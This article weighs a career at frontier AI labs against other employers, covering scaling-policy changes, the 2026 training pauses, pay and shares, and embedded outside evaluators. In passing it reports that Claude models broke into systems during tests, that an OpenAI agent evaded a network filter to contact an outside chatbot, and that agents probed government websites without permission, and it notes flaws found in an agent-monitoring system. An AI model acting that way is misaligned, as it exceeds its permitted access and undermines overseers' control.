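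The change also affected what staff could demand. In 2023, an employee who thought the protections were inadequate could tell her managers that the company's own policy required a pause. Under version 3.0, she has less to report because continuing in a close race is no longer a breach. The ways to raise concerns are better, though. Regular staff can read the full risk reports, and anyone who suspects a breach can report it anonymously to more than one person, with protection against retaliation.

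Anthropic's risk reports normally need approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If the case for going ahead depends largely on what rivals are doing, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's safety commitments. So the people who decide whether competition justifies a risk are still mostly executives and directors.

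### The pauses of 2026

Both companies voluntarily paused some of their work in the six months after Transformer reported on the new policy under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses".

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity |
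| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same concerns |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Three break-ins by Claude models during tests |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent that got round limits on its internet access on 20 September |

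The companies themselves described the August pauses, OpenAI in *Path to Astra* and Anthropic in its post of 31 August. News agencies disagreed about the cause of OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India, using OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites without permission over the summer.

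During these pauses, each company had to pay for idle chips and gave its competitors time to catch up. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November. So a leading lab can stop despite competition, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Anthropic's argument.

But the August pauses were much narrower than the one Anthropic had promised in 2023. They covered particular kinds of training and testing, and each company decided for itself when to restart. Most also came after an accident, whereas the 2023 pledge was supposed to stop training before a model became dangerous, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

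The closest thing to an exception came in early August, when OpenAI decided, based on a measured ability, to restrict work on Astra before its release.

After an accident, pausing is also in a company's interest. Another break-in could have brought more lawsuits and harsher regulation, and might have damaged OpenAI's systems. The incentives are weaker when a danger is only forecast, so the summer's pauses are limited evidence of what the labs would do in that case. Anthropic's policy probably didn't require it to stop in August. It used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1.

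### Did staff pressure matter?

Some employees wanted their companies to slow down long before the companies did. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, announced his resignation. In a public letter he wrote about how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions, but he didn't criticise any particular decision. Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy about two weeks later. Sharma hadn't mentioned the policy, and his departure didn't stop the change.

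The employees who signed July's open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had the advantage of numbers. A researcher who asks her company to slow down alone is in much the same position as a single lab. If she leaves, her employer can hire someone else. A company can't easily replace hundreds of people at once, and punishing them all would be awkward.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He worked on pre-training, the main work of building models, rather than on a safety team. NDTV reports that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money makes his warning stronger evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right.

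A few days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed embedded evaluators inside the labs, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but did not promise to slow down alone. This follows the same reasoning as version 3.0, because a lab can admit evaluators without falling far behind but could lose its position by slowing down alone.

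Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, wrote that Amodei was right. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. If the others will slow only when everyone does, a refusal by a company of Meta's size may prevent an agreement.

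It is hard to show that staff protests caused any of the pauses. The letter came out in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, so their effects can't be separated by timing. Both companies attributed their decisions to incidents and test results, which are enough to explain the pauses without the letter. A lab whose agents had just broken into another company would probably have stopped some of its work even if no employee had signed anything. Managers may have stopped work sooner or for longer because they knew how many of their staff were worried, but neither company has published evidence of this.

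The case that staff influenced Amodei's essay is stronger. Its title was almost the same as the letter's, and he published it within days of Coxon's resignation. The word "pacing" had come from a researcher, Jasmine Wang. But Amodei had other reasons to write. He thought AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry, and he had suggested in February that no company could slow down by itself. Staff may have given him a phrase and a receptive audience without changing his mind.

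Employees had a more traceable effect through their ordinary work. OpenAI restricted Astra after its staff tested the model, and it stopped an unsafe training run in September after learning what an agent had done. A test result gives executives a specific reason to stop and problem to fix, whereas with a petition they have to work out both themselves.

The clearest case of staff protest changing a decision at either company is still the revolt of November 2023, which helped to bring Altman back after OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive. Employees can therefore overrule even a board when nearly all of them act together. But as a result of this revolt, the Superalignment team lost its most powerful advocate.

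## Deciding between a lab, a university and other employers

People who get an offer from a lab have to guess what one more researcher, engineer or policy adviser would achieve there, and compare it with what they could do somewhere else. 80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs at frontier companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that others may be extremely harmful.

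80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in August 2024, and much has changed since. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic has dropped most of its duty to pause. California now protects some safety staff who report dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outside evaluators work on their premises, which gives applicants an option that barely existed in 2024.

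### Access and influence

People usually join a lab for the access it can offer to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. An employee also has a manager who can argue for her work in person, whereas an outside researcher has to hope that somebody at the company reads her paper, believes it and finds time to apply it. This matters most to people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, because outside ideas may take too long to reach the lab.

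Access is less useful for starting a new line of research, where the freedom that Nanda sees in a doctorate matters more. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, before the labs took it up.

Opponents of joining also say that access brings little control, because a new employee has to gain influence, keep her own judgement and then push a large organisation against its commercial interests. Several people who tried this at OpenAI left in 2024. 80,000 Hours partly agrees. It says people shouldn't take a job at a company mainly in the hope of changing its culture, and that an employee's criticism carries more weight if she is very good at her main work.

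In "Ten people on the inside", Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a rushed AI company where about ten employees worry about losing control of AI but the leaders mostly don't. These employees can't make the company careful, but they can gather evidence about its models and introduce protections that take little effort and don't get in their colleagues' way. If he is right, a safety researcher may achieve more at a company with very few such people than at one that already has hundreds, though she will probably enjoy the job less.

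Some applicants plan to do ordinary work and raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. This is a weak reason to join a lab. Junior staff may not see the most important evidence, and they are unlikely to get sensitive work again after raising the alarm once, so they will be tempted to wait for better proof. The danger may grow so gradually that no single document provides it.

### Speeding up dangerous AI

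The main argument against joining is that labs are racing to build something nobody knows how to make safe, and that most of their employees help them go faster. Safety staff can also speed them up. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models do what people want. It also made chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but admits that experts disagree about which research does.

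The strictest critics advise everyone against taking a job at a lab, even in safety. They think most safety work in labs either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to carry on, and leaves the hard problems unsolved.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives the views of eleven experts on jobs that make AI more capable. One of them gives an example of why lost time matters. Suppose a safety problem would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it, and that people will have only five years between inventing such AI and a disaster. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years at the slower rate. Anyone who brings the invention forward by a year leaves them one year less for that earlier work.

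Another expert replies that one person hardly changes the pace. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would have increased the total by less than 0.02 per cent. This is reassuring for a student, but an excellent engineer in a small team at a leading lab may contribute far more than the average author.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving and joined Anthropic in 2025, gave Wiblin a different defence that July. He argues that too many competitors don't want to slow down at all, so a careful company that withdrew would please its rivals and make it easier for them to recruit. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. He also argues that a competitive lab can develop cheap safety measures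 for others to copy and show the public what advanced models can do.

Karnofsky has a large financial stake in this argument, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president. He acknowledges that nobody could regard him as independent, wherever he worked. Many lab employees and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since endorsed a slower pace, which also complicates his case. If they meant it, more people in the industry would slow down together than he assumed, and outside pressure might achieve more. Meta's reluctance fits his view better.

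Applicants to post-training teams can no longer assume that their work will do little to advance frontier models. In 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that work after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, was generally less likely to speed up the most dangerous progress than building larger models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year, and reinforcement learning after pre-training has since become a major source of new abilities.

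An applicant can consistently join a frontier lab while believing that AI has more than a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, that no lab has an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would stop them all. She only has to think that the lab will carry on without her and that her own work there will make the outcome a little better. But this reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants the job, and her presence may lead outsiders to trust the company more than she does.

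### Would someone else do the job?

If the applicant says no, the company will probably offer the job to someone else, so she should count only the difference that her own acceptance makes. A simple formula is

value of taking the job = (*y* − *n*) + *e* − *s*.

Here *y* is the value of the safety work she would do in the job, and *n* is the value of what the next candidate would do in it. If she accepts, the next candidate works elsewhere, and *e* is the value of that work. The harm she would do by speeding up dangerous AI more than the next candidate would have is *s*. All the numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

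| Assumption | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Starting case | (10 − 7) + 4 − 2 | 5 |
| The next candidate is just as good | (10 − 10) + 4 − 2 | 2 |
| The next candidate would otherwise leave the field | (10 − 7) + 0 − 2 | 1 |
| The applicant speeds up dangerous AI four times as much | (10 − 7) + 4 − 8 | −1 |
| The next candidate would otherwise build more powerful models for a rival | (10 − 7) − 4 − 2 | −3 |

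In the starting case, the job does more harm than good if *s* is greater than 7, or if taking the job pushes the next candidate into harmful work. It still does more good than harm if the next candidate is equally good, although applicants often worry about this most.

A positive value isn't enough to justify choosing the lab, because the applicant could also do useful work elsewhere. Suppose her work at a university would be worth 4. Her work at the lab would then be worth 1 more in the starting case but less in every other row, so a small change in any of the assumptions would reverse the decision.

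The formula assumes that the lab has a fixed number of posts. If the lab would hire both candidates, the applicant displaces nobody, so *n* and *e* drop out and *s* becomes the full amount of speeding up she does. 80,000 Hours thinks high salaries and fast hiring are signs that labs are short of talent, which makes it plausible that they would hire both candidates for many engineering jobs. This is less plausible for well-known safety teams, which get many more applicants than they can take.

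80,000 Hours considers replaceability too hard to model to give it much weight, and it particularly distrusts people who use it as an excuse. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the job better than the next person, which could mean doing more harm if the job is harmful. Common-sense morality also gives a reason to refuse harmful work even when someone else will do it. Estimating replaceability is most useful for finding which assumption a decision depends on, so that the applicant can ask the employer about it.

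### Changes in one's own views

People tend to adopt the opinions of those they work with. One expert in *Anonymous advice* wouldn't be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn skills, made friends there, came to admire the models and ended up thinking the risks were overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced her at the start. Another has seen lab staff drift towards the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and blames this partly on wishful thinking and social pressure.

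A new lab employee's colleagues are a biased sample of informed opinion because they chose to work there, and she herself has more to gain from optimism than from pessimism. Her colleagues may still be right. They know more about the models than most outsiders, and she won't learn from them if she resolves never to agree with them. Outsiders who spend all their time with pessimists will also find it hard to change their minds.

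80,000 Hours advises people who join to keep friends outside the company, spend time with other safety researchers and stay ready to leave. It would also help to list, before starting, the events that would be reasons to resign. Without this list, each new incident is likely to look only slightly worse than the last. A public list is better still, because friends can ask about it.

Anthropic employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI risk. Newcomers will find many colleagues who share their concerns, but if the group all makes the same mistake, there will be few equally well-informed people outside the company to point it out.

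### What the job does for a career

80,000 Hours believes that for many people a frontier company is one of the best places to build a career in AI safety. Employees learn how companies build the most advanced models, meet people who will influence the field and gain a credential that impresses later employers. One of the organisation's anonymous experts thinks the skills junior technical staff gain probably outweigh the danger they add, even if making AI more capable is quite harmful.

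Lab jobs are now so hard to get that anyone who receives an offer can probably do good research already, which weakens the argument for taking one for its career value. Labs also reorganise often, and a newcomer may get less teaching than she would from a good supervisor. The argument is therefore strongest for people who need to learn large-scale engineering, and weaker for experienced researchers with a clear idea of their own.

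Having worked at a lab can also be a disadvantage. Government bodies and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who still owns shares in a company she would have to assess. Such moves are still possible, as METR's hiring of Tom Cunningham from OpenAI shows, but a lab applicant who hopes to become a regulator later should find out how quickly she could sell her shares.

A job can also restrict public writing. The dismissals at OpenAI show why the terms should be clear in advance. In 2025, Anthropic agreed that one senior hire would need approval only for writing about his work there. He could otherwise publish freely on AI as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. Other applicants can ask for the same terms, and have the most bargaining power before they sign.

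### Pay, shares and leaving early

Labs pay far more than universities or governments. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness post at $555,000 plus shares. Mid-level engineers and researchers at Anthropic were reportedly getting offers worth about $550,000 a year in late 2025. Large American universities commonly advertise salaries of $100,000 to $200,000 for new computer science professors for a nine-month year, and the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid $37,000 in 2025.

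Government pay falls between lab and university pay. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority, and the main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200. Pay puts government institutes at a disadvantage, so they compete mainly by offering the chance to influence policy and to work on models from several companies.

Shares usually make up a large part of a lab's offer. In this hypothetical example, an employee receives a grant worth $800,000 on the day she joins, which vests over four years. A quarter vests at the end of the first year, with nothing before then, and the rest vests in equal monthly amounts over the next three years. The last column shows what she gives up if the share price has doubled by the time she leaves.

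| Leaves after | Keeps | Gives up | Gives up if the price has doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 months | $0 | $800,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 18 months | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 years | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 4 years | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the company does well, leaving after a year and a half costs her a million dollars. 80,000 Hours reports that some people at AI companies stay longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs". Companies tend to give further grants before the first has fully vested, so she may never reach the stage shown in the last row. If the company isn't publicly listed, she may be able to sell her vested shares only when it organises a sale.

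Shares also create a conflict of interest for people who judge risk. Suppose the same employee finds a problem in a new model and expects that delaying its release would cut the share price by 5 per cent. If she stays for all four years, the delay would cost her $40,000 at the original price. The company's leaders would lose more because they own many more shares. A professor without shares would lose no money from the delay.

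Some safety staff at Anthropic say that their shares hardly influence them and that their colleagues' opinions matter more. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own biases. An employee with shares may be more persuasive inside the company when she argues for a delay, because everyone can see that she would lose money too. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reassuring report is honest or influenced by the money its writers stand to make.

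A company could reduce the conflict of interest by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash instead of shares. Paying them less would push good researchers towards jobs that make models more powerful. An employee can also pledge her shares to charity, and Anthropic matches such gifts within limits. She would then not get rich from those shares, but she would still have a reason to want the share price to rise, because she could give more.

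### Government, nonprofit and shared posts

People can test frontier models without working for the companies that built them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both employ researchers, and their findings go to officials who can propose laws. Both organisations also depend on politics; in 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the American one, which had been called the AI Safety Institute.

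Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research have grown since 80,000 Hours revised its advice. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It plans to spend the money on work including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and research into how far AI is speeding up its own development. That month METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but a company with secrets to protect will ask about such incidents.

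Evaluators can criticise every lab, and their job doesn't require them to make anyone's model more powerful. But they need the labs' permission to see anything that isn't public, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

A university researcher can also combine the two kinds of work by taking leave, as Anton Korinek did, or by working part-time, as OpenAI's economists in residence do. A professor who does this can return to a secure job if she comes to distrust the lab, but she has to follow both employers' rules. Before she starts, the two employers should agree on who owns her results and which results her students may use.

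One of the experts in *Anonymous advice* would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spent some time in labs and some time outside them. Leaves of absence and part-time posts make this easier. Without them, moving takes determination, because each promotion makes it more comfortable to stay.

### Evaluators who work inside labs

OpenAI has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, so embedded evaluators aren't an entirely new idea. But outside testers usually had limited access and little control over what they could publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

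Anthropic announced a much freer arrangement on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

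Anthropic is creating three levels of evaluator, and METR is the only one on the highest. Like METR, evaluators on the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, but they get less information. Those on the lowest level answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest level and is reviewing part of a risk report.

Evaluators should be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, so its donors pay for most of the work, although companies give it free access to their models.

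Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of keeping permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is flattering to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic selected METR and no law requires it to continue the arrangement. The comparison would be much closer if California assigned evaluators by lottery, as Anthropic has proposed.

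OpenAI had already run a shorter pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't reveal where OpenAI had made redactions. The summary describes flaws in the system, but readers can't tell how much is missing.

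OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares Apollo's terms with the two earlier arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | One from each | Six |
| Time | From October 2026 | Three weeks in summer 2026 | Four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
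| Main limits | No customer data, privileged information or model designs | An escort on site, and computers that stayed in the building | No internal messaging, and OpenAI can withhold items for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions in public | A summary, with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

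Apollo's terms include a useful protection: OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are stricter about conversations. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

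Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many researchers think the new agreements fall short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so an employee with a serious concern might well decide to say nothing.

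OpenAI replies that nobody has yet agreed on standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also links the programme to the White House accord it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord promises independent assessment of safety controls, a lower standard than Altman's.

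The four organisations also have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems during training, so a job there would be closer to consulting than to inspection. None of the four will mainly check whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

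For someone who wants access to a lab without owning shares in it, METR's posts at Anthropic are probably the best option, though there are only six. But embedded evaluators can't fix the problems they find or stop a launch. The job would frustrate an engineer who wants to build protections, while a researcher who mainly wants the public to know what is happening might prefer it to a job on Anthropic's own staff.

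### Questions to ask before accepting an offer

An applicant can ask her future manager most of these questions, but someone who has left the team is worth asking too.

- **What has this team changed in the past year, and who had to agree?** The argument from access depends on somebody using the work. A good answer names a particular model, rule or decision.
- **Which other teams use the results, and for what?** If the main users train more powerful models, the risk of speeding up dangerous AI is higher than the job title suggests.
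- **If I say no, will you hire someone else, leave the post empty, or hire us both anyway?** The answer determines which version of the replaceability calculation applies.
- **Can the company move me to other work without my consent?** 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for different roles.
- **How much contact can I have with researchers outside, and who approves it?** People who talk only to colleagues are more likely to drift towards the company's views without noticing. The rules should be in writing.
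- **What can I publish, and what will I have to sign when I leave?** An academic who hopes to return to a university needs work she can show, and a future regulator needs to be free to criticise.
- **When do my shares vest, when can I sell them, and can I take cash instead?** She should work out what leaving after 18 months would cost, and whether she could afford it.
- **If the job is with an evaluator, who pays, who can end the arrangement, and can we say when something has been withheld?** An evaluator who can't disclose a redaction may unintentionally make a lab look safer than it is.

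Before her first day, she should also write down what would make her resign, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI.
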